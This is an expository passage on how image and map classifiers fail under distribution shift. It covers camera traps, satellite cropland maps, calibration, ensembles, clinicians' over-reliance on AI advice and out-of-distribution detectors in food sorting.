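A camera trap is a camera that ecologists leave in the wild to take pictures whenever it detects heat or motion. Because the camera stays in one place, a network can learn to recognize its site, much as the forest model learned locations. If most of the raccoon pictures come from one camera beside a stream, the network can learn to use the stream to identify raccoons.

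In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested how well a network trained at some camera sites identifies animals at others, using pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained the network on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even days. It misclassified 19% of the animal pictures that the same cameras took on odd days, and 41% of those from nine new sites. The new sites were in the same region and had the same species in a similar overall mix, so a change of site was enough to double the error.

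With pictures cropped to the animal, the error was 8% at the old sites and 20% at the new ones. Cropping away most of the scenery more than halved both error rates, but the error at the new sites was still more than double that at the old ones. A cropped picture keeps the site's light and camera angle, much as Paul's masked rice leaves kept the colour of the original photographs.

*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 studies and found that performance dropped by about six to nearly seventy points at new sites. The largest drop was in a vision-language model whose accuracy was 84.77% on African pictures and 16.17% on American ones. Only 62% of the studies tested a model beyond its training data at all, and that share has not risen since 2020.

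The models that transferred well had broad training data. One detector trained on pictures from a single temperate forest site had 96% accuracy there but 47% in semi-arid heathland, no better than chance. At the same heathland sites, MegaDetector found 98% of the animals, and 99% of its detections were correct. MegaDetector has an easier task because it locates animals without naming the species, but its developers also trained it on millions of pictures from many projects.

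Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, compared four freely available models on pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA uses MegaDetector to find the animal and a second network to assign it to one of 33 African groups. YOLOv10x and YOLO26x find and name the animal in one step. All three were trained on pictures from the same regional collection, which included none from the test datasets. SpeciesNet is a global model with more than 2,000 labels.

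| Model | Correct species | Found an animal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 90.1% | 98.4% |
| YOLOv10x | 55.6% | 76.6% |
| YOLO26x | 54.7% | 75.5% |
| SpeciesNet | 53.0% | 97.7% |

DeepFaune-SSA scored between 89% and 91% in desert, savanna and woodland, so a model can clearly perform well at new sites. SpeciesNet named a species in 57% of the pictures and was right in 94% of those. Its low score comes mainly from the other pictures, most of which it gave a correct but broader label, such as "mammal". Fergus counts these labels as wrong because a ranger waiting for a rhinoceros alert would not get one, but anyone who looks at the output can see that the label is vague. The YOLO detectors failed silently. They found nothing in about a quarter of the pictures, and their output for a missed hyena is the same as for an empty picture triggered by the wind.

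Fergus argues that the shared regional data isolates the effect of the two-step design. But both parts of DeepFaune-SSA build on models that had much broader earlier training, and that training may explain some of its lead.

The test also leaves out seven of the 33 groups, including the giant pangolin, because they don't appear in the pictures. DeepFaune-SSA labelled 76 pictures of aardvarks as giant pangolins, and the test can't show how often the model would recognise a real one.

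A modest amount of local data can recover much of the loss. In one study that Alsini reviews, researchers adapted a global classifier to 15 species of the Australian Wet Tropics. The adapted classifier had a macro-F1 of 96.4 in the areas that supplied its pictures and 90.9 in new areas. A model built only from local pictures scored 83.9 in those new areas.

### Cropland and wealth from satellites

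Food-security agencies use cropland maps to decide where to look for failing harvests in satellite images. Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023), in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, checked 11 public maps against 3,386 reference points in eight countries. The maps' average F1 for cropland ranged from 21 in Mali to 71 in Rwanda. In every country, all 11 maps agreed on cropland in less than 0.5% of pixels. A majority vote of the maps had an average F1 of 65, the same as each of the two best maps.

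The map from Esri, a mapping-software company, was about 98% accurate in Mali even though it marked none of the reference points as cropland. Only about 2% of the points were cropland, so the map scored well for the same reason as the program that always prints "healthy". A monitoring system that relied on the map would have missed almost every field.

The agreement figure makes the maps look worse than they are, because a single map that misses most cropland prevents unanimity everywhere. Mali's low F1 is also partly due to how rare cropland is there. Kerner and colleagues tested the maps only in these eight countries, so their results don't separate the effect of a new region from the effects of small fields and frequent cloud. The results do show that a user in Mali can't rely on a map's global accuracy.

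Wealth estimates have a similar problem at national borders. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, describes a method for places with few household surveys. Researchers train a network to predict night-time lights from daytime satellite images, then use the features it learned to predict the wealth of surveyed places. Across five African countries, the method explained up to 75% of the variation in local economic conditions.

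*Poverty Prediction with Public Landsat 7 Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning* (2017) describes a stricter test that left out each of five countries in turn. The researchers concluded that such models are suited to ranking places within a country that has some survey data, but "may struggle with extrapolating across country borders". One plausible reason is concept shift. A metal roof can indicate a rich household where most roofs are thatch, but it is a weak sign of wealth where nearly every house has one.

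Geospatial foundation models, which developers train on huge collections of satellite data for many uses, may not solve this problem. AlphaEarth, from Google DeepMind, condenses a year of observations of each ten-metre square into 64 numbers. Its training images came from about five million locations worldwide. Users still train an ordinary classifier on those numbers with their own labels.

Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Classification*, trained crop classifiers on fields in five US counties and tested them on maize, rice and wheat in northern India. The classifiers had a macro-F1 of 32.6 with AlphaEarth embeddings and 49.3 with a few simple measures of the seasonal cycle. Labeling every field as wheat would have scored about 30 if the test fields had the same mix of the three crops as the Indian dataset. AlphaEarth was trained on global data,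 but the crop labels came only from the United States, where the sampled fields were on average hundreds of times larger than those in India.

In *Harvesting AlphaEarth*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness within the United States. Models based on AlphaEarth could compete with purpose-built ones at predicting yields and mapping tillage by county when they had local training data, but they transferred less well to other areas.

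Rankings of these models based on scores from different papers deserve little trust. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), an audit of 152 papers, documents 47 score gaps of at least five points between papers that described the same model and benchmark. Goyal and colleagues avoid that problem because they ran both sides of their comparison themselves.

### The area of applicability

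Meyer and Pebesma propose a way to mark the parts of a map that fall outside its model's training domain. They define the area of applicability as the area where the model's average error should match its cross-validation error.

The modeller first puts all predictors on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation, then multiplies each by its importance $w_j$ in the trained model. For every map square $k$, the next step is to find the nearest training plot in terms of these weighted predictors, not in kilometres. Dividing that distance by the average distance $\bar d$ between training plots gives a dissimilarity index:

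$$DI_k = \frac{1}{\bar d}\,\min_i \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_{kj}-x_{ij})^2}$$

Suppose rainfall has an importance of 3, temperature has 1, and $\bar d$ is 5. A square that differs from its nearest training plot by 0.5 standard deviations in rainfall and 2 in temperature has an index of 0.5. If the two differences were swapped, the index would be 1.2, because the model depends more on rainfall.

To set the threshold, the modeller computes the same index for each training plot, using the distance to the nearest plot in a different fold, and takes the value that 95% of the plots fall below. If the threshold is 0.6, the modeller keeps the square with an index of 0.5 and masks the one with 1.2.

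Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95% level by simulating 972 mapping tasks in Europe for which they knew the true value everywhere. At that level, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error on average, while the error outside was considerably larger. In one example with 50 training plots and values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside.

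The mask depends on how the cross-validation folds are chosen. In an example with clustered plots, random folds gave an expected error of 0.021 over a small area, and spatial folds gave 0.039 over a considerably larger area. The true errors were 0.024 and 0.043, so both estimates were roughly right, but each was valid only for its own mask.

The index can't detect concept shift, because it compares only the predictors. Two forests with the same rainfall, terrain and colour in satellite images get the same index even if loggers cleared one of them thirty years ago. Predictions inside the area can also be poor. When the predictors are weak, as in the central African forest model, the cross-validation error is large, and the mask only marks where to expect an error of that size. The simulations don't test this case well, because the simulated values depended closely on the predictors.

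A single isolated training plot is enough to bring similar places inside the area, so Meyer and colleagues suggest also reporting how many training plots lie within the threshold of each square. The mask can also hide correct predictions, because the model doesn't always fail in unfamiliar places.

The method works best with a modest number of meaningful predictors. Distances between the raw pixels of two photographs mean little, so for image models researchers usually measure the distance between the neural network's internal representations of the photographs.

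## Why the model stays confident

The area of applicability adds a measure of distance from the training data, which an ordinary classifier lacks. A classifier's confidence depends only on how its scores for the labels it can assign compare with one another, so it can be high for an input unlike anything in training.

### From scores to percentages

Most classifiers use a function called softmax to turn the labels' scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ into probabilities:

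$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

The exponentials in softmax make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Adding 10 to every score would not change the results, because the extra factor cancels, so only the gaps between scores matter. With two labels and a gap of $g$, the confidence in the higher-scoring label is $1/(1+e^{-g})$.

Suppose a blighted tomato leaf scores 12 for "blight" and 10 for "healthy", while an aubergine leaf scores 1 and -1. The aubergine's low scores might suggest that neither label fits, but softmax uses only the difference between scores. That difference is 2 for both leaves, so both get "blight, 88%".

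### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that in a common kind of network, built from ReLU units, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which several of the crop studies used, are ReLU networks.

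As long as no unit switches between the two states, the whole network is a linear formula. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula. The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line.

1. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually enters a region and stays there.
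2. In that last region, the score of label $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Unless two labels have identical weights $v_k$, one label has the largest $v_k\cdot x$ for almost every direction. Its lead over every other label then grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
3. Softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a confidence that approaches 100%.

For example, if two labels have equal constants $a_k$ and the gap is 2 at some point in the last region, confidence there is 88%. Twice as far out, the gap is 4 and confidence is 98.2%. At four times the distance, the gap is 8 and confidence is 99.97%, even though the input is no more typical of blight.

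Hein and colleagues also tested this on trained networks by multiplying images of random noise until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The theorem doesn't strictly cover images, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. But when the researchers forced the multiplied images back into the valid range, over 98% still got more than 95% confidence.

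Dividing all the scores by a constant only means that an input has to be further from the training data before the model reaches the same confidence. Changing the network itself can help. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output and proves that, in a ReLU network, this class gets the highest score far from the training data.

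Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every label the same probability on noise images. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on pictures of house numbers, which it had no labels for, from 80% to 26%. But its confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs that also have other labels but are more similar to those in CIFAR-10.

### A familiar cue with a different meaning

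Most of the failures in the earlier sections are closer to the CIFAR-100 case. A phone picture of a leaf has ordinary pixel values, and a chest X-ray from another hospital still looks like a chest X-ray. The theorem does little to explain the model's high confidence on such inputs. A second explanation is that the input often contains a cue the model relies on, but the cue no longer predicts the same answer.

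The classifier with a brightness cue and a symptom cue, from the section on crop diseases, shows how this works. Its average confidence on the laboratory's pictures matches its 98% accuracy there. On the farm, the two cues agree on only half of the leaves:

| Leaves on the farm | Share of leaves | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 50% | 99.8% | 90% |
| Cues disagree | 50% | 84% | 10% |
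| All | 100% | 92% | 50% |

Accuracy falls by 48 points, but average confidence falls by only six. On pictures where the classifier is wrong nine times in ten, its confidence is still 84%. That is the correct probability for a laboratory picture with those two cues, so the arithmetic is not at fault.

### Why recalibrating at home is not enough

Researchers usually measure such a mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin. The two-cue classifier has an ECE of 0 in the laboratory and 0.42 on the farm.

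Temperature scaling is the standard fix for overconfidence. A developer divides every score by one number $T$, chosen so that the probabilities best fit held-out data. With $T=2$, a gap of 4 between two scores shrinks to 2 and the top label's probability falls from 98.2% to 88%, but the chosen label stays the same. The developer normally has held-out data only from the training domain. The two-cue classifier is already calibrated there, so the best $T$ is 1 and its confidence on the farm doesn't change.

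Tuning $T$ alone wouldn't fix this classifier's calibration, even with labelled data from the farm. When the cues disagree, the classifier is right 10% of the time, but with two labels its confidence in the label it predicts can't fall below 50%.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that temperature scaling does not reliably correct a model's confidence on shifted data. They distorted test images in 80 ways (16 kinds of distortion at five strengths). On CIFAR-10, scaling reduced the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.127 to 0.049, but ECE was still 0.180 or more for a quarter of the distortions. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing some of the category codes in its data at random. Scaling raised that model's median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

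Newer pretrained models still have this problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders (networks that condense a picture into a list of numbers) on four collections of satellite and aerial images. Each encoder had a small classifier on top. Adding simulated cloud at the third of five severities reduced mean accuracy from 84% to 34%. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, it also raised expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from about 0.03 to 0.400. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left that error at 0.403.

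Heavy cloud hides the ground, so no model could have kept its accuracy, but a well-calibrated one would have lowered its confidence to match. Withholding answers on the least confident 10% of images also helped less as the cloud thickened, because many of the errors were made with high confidence. Using a different type of classifier on top of the encoders roughly halved the expected calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

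Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the encoders pretrained on satellite images were more overconfident because their internal representations changed less when image quality fell, so the confidence of the classifier on top also fell less. These representations still lost as much useful information as those of the other encoders. The evidence is a correlation across a small set of encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its representations also changed little.

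Simulated clouds are a limited test. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested 420 models across eight tasks, using real changes of scanner, hospital, region and staining method. Starting from a large pretrained model gave better calibration under shift than training from scratch. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images, also improved calibration under shift, but often made it worse on data from the training domain. Adding the textures probably works by raising $T$, which would lower confidence on all inputs.

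Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer network designs were underconfident, rather than overconfident, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Distorting the images raised the models' confidence relative to their accuracy, which partly offset the underconfidence and lowered their expected calibration error (ECE). Temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, so it could no longer offset the effect of distortion. At the worst distortions, the scaled version of one of the three models, EVA, had an ECE 0.034 higher than the unscaled version. A developer who checks calibration only on undistorted images would choose the scaled version. Hekler and colleagues also tested four medical image collections and found that findings from ImageNet transferred poorly to them, so a hospital can't count on underconfidence to offset the effect of distortion.

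### What disagreement between models reveals

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task, usually copies of one network that start from different random weights. The user gets the average of their predictions. If three of five networks give blight a probability of 95% and the others give it 10% and 20%, the average is 63%, and the disagreement is a warning.

Ensembles have a good record. In Ovadia and colleagues' test, averaging ten networks lowered the upper-quartile ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.288 to 0.110, further than temperature scaling did, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that ensembles improved calibration under real shifts, most of all when they calibrated each network before averaging. (The texture pictures often made ensembles worse.)

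Disagreement between models can also reveal a change in the input that barely affects a single model's confidence. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) reports a test on 271 brain-tumour cases with artificially degraded scans. Disagreement among three networks rose by about 23% under severe uneven brightness and 31% under severe blur, while a single network's confidence barely changed. However, the networks' tumour outlines got only slightly worse, so the test did not cover cases where segmentation collapses.

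Whether networks disagree depends on what happens to the cue they rely on. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three groups, and coloured each training image according to its group. When shown uncoloured zeros, the networks were almost fully confident but mostly contradicted one another, because the training data did not determine how to classify a zero without colour.

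On the farm, by contrast, the brightness cue is still there. If five networks have all learned that dark paper means blight, all five will call a healthy leaf blighted on a cloudy day, and their average will be as confident as any one of them. Starting the networks from different random weights doesn't help much when they all learn from the same pictures. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that models which agree on the same shortcut show no conflict.

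Different networks tend to rely on the same cue. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), researchers trained four network designs on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, either of which was enough to predict the label. Shuffling the vehicles between test images left AUROC at 1.00, while shuffling the digits cut it to between 0.50 and 0.52. All four networks had learned the digit and ignored the vehicle, so an ensemble of them would agree on the wrong answer when the digit pointed to the wrong label.

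*Anatomy of a failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result with real tissue. The researchers trained networks to find prostate tumours in infrared images, which record the tissue's chemistry. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 83.9% for ordinary stained slides of the same tissue. They then reduced each infrared image to its average spectrum, which removed all shapes and textures, and trained again. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The networks trained on full images and those trained on averages gave the same answer 84% of the time, whereas equally accurate networks with independent errors would agree about 64% of the time. The full-image networks had apparently made little use of shape, and someone who saw only their 76.4% accuracy would have had no reason to suspect this.

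The problem also affects graph neural networks, which handle data about connected items, such as the atoms in a molecule. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found that on eight datasets, separately trained networks made such similar predictions that an ensemble was only marginally better than one network. Using models from different developers may not prevent shared errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two language models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models.

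Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, while strong disagreement is a good reason to check it.

### People who follow wrong advice

A person can catch a confident error, but many people follow wrong advice even when they have the skill to reject it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

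Those gaps overstate the harm, because the higher figures include the help that correct suggestions gave. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a cleaner comparison, because people interpreted X-ray images both before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. Committing to an answer first may have made participants less susceptible to wrong feedback. By these figures, advice that is right at least three times in four clearly improves accuracy overall, which is also why users come to rely on it. After a move to a new population, the advice may be wrong far more often while looking the same.

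People sometimes accept answers they doubt. In a small experiment, mostly with nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. One explanation it offers is that the recommendations were hard to verify. It contrasts this result with a study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI when classifying images in their own specialty. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

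Showing users more of the model's output may not help. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomized study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations of its output only partly prevented this. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, and that their confidence did not track the tool's accuracy. The tool's developers plan to display the model's certainty beside each suggestion. This could help in the population the tool was built for, but outside that population the displayed certainty may be wrong too.

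Over-reliance isn't universal. Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, ten describe over-reliance or related biases, while others describe clinicians who dismissed alerts or distrusted the system. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with medical training. The farmers in the Nuru test, who misdiagnosed most cassava leaves on their own, would be much less likely than a radiologist to recognise a wrong answer.

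## Flagging unfamiliar inputs one at a time

Developers can't rely on a classifier's confidence or its user to identify unfamiliar inputs, so they can add an out-of-distribution detector, a separate check on every input. It works like selective classification, except that the score $s(x)$ is meant to measure how familiar the input is. The detector computes this score from the classifier's output or internal values, and the system flags any input that scores below the threshold $\tau$. Developers usually set $\tau$ so that 95% of held-out familiar inputs pass, which requires no unfamiliar data. Many detectors also don't require retraining the classifier.

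### Four scores

Maximum softmax probability is simply the classifier's confidence in the label it chose:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k p_k(x)$$

The energy score uses the labels' raw scores $f_k$, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=\ln\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

This is always close to the largest raw score, so it is high when at least one label has strong support.

In the previous section, a blighted tomato leaf scored 12 for "blight" and 10 for "healthy", while an aubergine leaf scored 1 and -1. Maximum softmax probability is 0.88 for both leaves, so no threshold on it can separate them. The energy score is $\ln(e^{12}+e^{10})=12.1$ for the tomato leaf and $\ln(e^{1}+e^{-1})=1.1$ for the aubergine leaf, so a threshold of 5 would pass the tomato leaf and flag the aubergine leaf. This works only because the aubergine leaf's raw scores are low. If the leaf had a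 dark patch that the network treats as strong evidence of blight, its energy score would be high too.

The other two scores use the network's features, the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that it computes just before the labels' scores. Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features are from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

$$d_M(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

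The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features of training pictures vary around their class average, and its inverse gives more weight to differences in features that vary little. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Blighted leaves average 4 on the first and 1 on the second, and the aubergine leaf has values of 6 and 3. It differs from the average by 2 on both features, so its squared distance is $(2/2)^2+(2/0.5)^2=1+16=17$. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of blighted leaves have a squared distance below 6, so the detector flags the aubergine leaf, assuming the healthy class is further away.

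Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It compares the input with individual training pictures:

$$d_k(x)=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_{(k)})\rVert$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the training picture with the $k$-th closest features. For both distances, a low value means that the input looks familiar.

### What an FPR95 of 60% means in use

Researchers often compare detectors by FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Flagging at random would give an FPR95 of 95%, and a perfect detector would get 0%. At an FPR95 of 60%, the detector accepts about 600 of 1,000 photos of a new crop as familiar and flags 50 of 1,000 photos of the old crop.

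As with sepsis alerts, a flag is less useful when the event is rare. If only 10 of 1,000 photos show aubergines, this detector flags four of them and about 50 tomato leaves. Only about one in every 13 or 14 flagged photos would show an aubergine, so someone checking them might well stop.

### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that small adjustments won't make these scores reliable. The user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but distance scores only measure whether the input's features are unusual, and confidence-based scores whether the network is uncertain which label to choose. An unfamiliar input can have ordinary features and a clear best label, so both kinds of score can miss it.

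They demonstrate this with a network that sorts small photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because the task didn't require telling cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The same could happen with the aubergine leaf. A network that can tell blighted from healthy tomato leaves without the second feature may never learn to compute it. The aubergine's squared distance would then be 1, which is normal for a tomato leaf.

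To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Real detectors can't train on the unfamiliar pictures they must flag, so the classifier's errors give a rough lower limit on the errors of any detector that uses those features. With four networks trained on ImageNet, the classifier still could not cleanly separate the harder collections of unfamiliar pictures from the familiar ones.

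Real detectors also lose accuracy because most features are irrelevant to a given kind of unfamiliar input and only add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But in the network studied most closely, the directions that helped with one collection of unfamiliar inputs made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what inputs will arrive can't choose the right directions.

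Confidence-based scores can flag familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects from its list of labels, so low confidence is reasonable even though the picture is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with pictures of objects outside the list, AUROC was only about 0.6. The scores can also miss a new object that strongly resembles those under one label. On pictures of striped textures, for example, they did no better than chance. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, these scores had an average FPR95 above 60%.

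### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

Outlier exposure, a common remedy, trains the network to be uncertain about unrelated pictures, much as Hein and colleagues did with noise. Li and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with and without outlier exposure. It improved detection on most collections of new objects, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

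It also made the network less accurate at its main task, both on ordinary test pictures and on familiar objects in changed conditions, where accuracy fell by over 10%. For a crop model, this could mean flagging more aubergines as unfamiliar but misdiagnosing more tomato leaves photographed with a new phone.

Adding a label for "anything else" has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice.

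A developer could instead model the familiar data directly and flag inputs that the model considers improbable. Li and colleagues use a small example to show that a more accurate model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. Let familiar inputs be numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, and unfamiliar ones be numbers from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats numbers far from 0 in either direction as improbable. It ranks a familiar number $X$ and an unfamiliar number $Y$ correctly when $|Y|>|X|$, which happens when $Y-X$ and $Y+X$ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.9214, so

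$$\text{AUROC}=0.9214^2+0.0786^2\approx 0.855$$

A detector that treats larger numbers as less familiar scores 0.921. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data far to the left of 0 would rank the numbers the same way. The detector beats the perfect model only because the unfamiliar numbers happen to lie to the right. If their mean were -2, the detector would score 0.079, while the perfect model would still score 0.855.

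Broad pretraining is more promising, because a network trained on varied data develops features that its final task doesn't need. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs might still keep them apart after developers adapt it to sort airplanes, cats and trucks. Li and colleagues agree that such training generally improves detection, but found that progress on difficult cases is slow. With the largest network they tested, which had trained on internet-scale data, even the classifier that had seen the unfamiliar pictures fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best detector that hadn't seen them did worse.

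The best reply to that argument is that a score can be useful without measuring exactly what the user wants to know. If unfamiliar inputs usually have unusual features, distance from the training data is a good substitute. How often this holds depends on the model and the inputs it receives in use, so it has to be tested.

### Almonds, wheat and kernels

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) provide such a test for food sorting in *ICONIC-444*. They took more than 3.1 million pictures of objects falling through a prototype industrial sorting machine, then trained networks on four tasks involving seven classes of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 kinds of food. The networks were 93–96% accurate on familiar items and fairly well calibrated.

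The researchers tested 22 detectors on near cases (other foods), far cases (non-food objects such as glass and stones) and extreme cases (unrelated photographs from public collections). The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that passed, averaged over the four tasks and two network designs. GRAM, the best detector overall, checks whether features at several depths of the network correlate as they did in training.

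| Detector | Near, FPR95 | Far, FPR95 | Extreme, FPR95 | Near, FPR99 | Far, FPR99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 87.8% | 82.5% |
| Energy | 59.8% | 48.6% | 55.5% | 78.7% | 69.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48.2% | 36.9% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 43.8% | 33.6% | 18.9% | 65.5% | 57.9% |
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 54.6% | 36.9% |

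Every detector in the table did worse on near cases than on far ones, and the distance scores did better than the confidence-based ones. GRAM still failed to flag more than a third of the unfamiliar foods. The energy score failed to flag more than half of the unrelated photographs, which a person would never mistake for items on a sorting line.

Krumpl and colleagues added the last two columns because a food producer usually can't afford to throw away 5% of its good product. FPR99 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold passes 99% of familiar ones. Raising that requirement from 95% to 99% nearly doubles GRAM's error rate on non-food objects. A detector with a good AUROC can still pass most unfamiliar inputs at this setting. OpenMax, an older detector, had an AUROC of 0.90 on far cases but an FPR99 of 80%.

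Some of the errors are understandable. On the almond task, GRAM passed 79.4% of blanched peanuts, which look much like almonds but could harm someone with a peanut allergy, and 31.6% of one class of glass shards, which are shaped like pieces of almond shell. Its errors on wood pellets and cigarette butts are less understandable. It passed 90.6% of the pellets and 57.6% of the butts.

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a later paper by the same team, reports results for each task. The table shows the paper's AUROC results for one network design, ResNet-18, averaged over near, far and extreme cases.

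| Detector | Almonds | Wheat | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Energy | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

On the wheat task, the energy score did worse than chance, tending to rate unfamiliar objects as more familiar than wheat. This may be because inputs far from the training data can produce very large scores, an effect Hein and colleagues described. Mahalanobis distance did almost perfectly on the same task, which is good evidence that a distance score can work without any examples of unfamiliar objects.

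That success depended on the network. With ResNet-18, Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 32% on near cases and 14% on far ones. With a small transformer, the figures were 68% and 62%. The team's new detector, PRISM, combines features from all depths of the network. Its results varied less between the two networks, with 21% and 9% on ResNet-18 and 34% and 14% on the transformer.

A sorting machine is also a favourable setting for detectors. Every picture shows one object against the same blue background, under the same lamps. Krumpl and colleagues think this uniformity makes the features more orderly and so helps the detectors that use them. Photographs that farmers take in their fields vary much more, so detectors would probably do worse on them.

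### Unfamiliar objects inside ImageNet

In most benchmarks, the unfamiliar pictures come from a different collection than the familiar ones, so a detector may react to the style of photograph instead of the new object. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, reduced this problem by finding unfamiliar objects in ImageNet's own validation set. They started with 2,597 pictures that an earlier relabelling project could not match to any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and kept 655 whose subject they could identify as something outside the list. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

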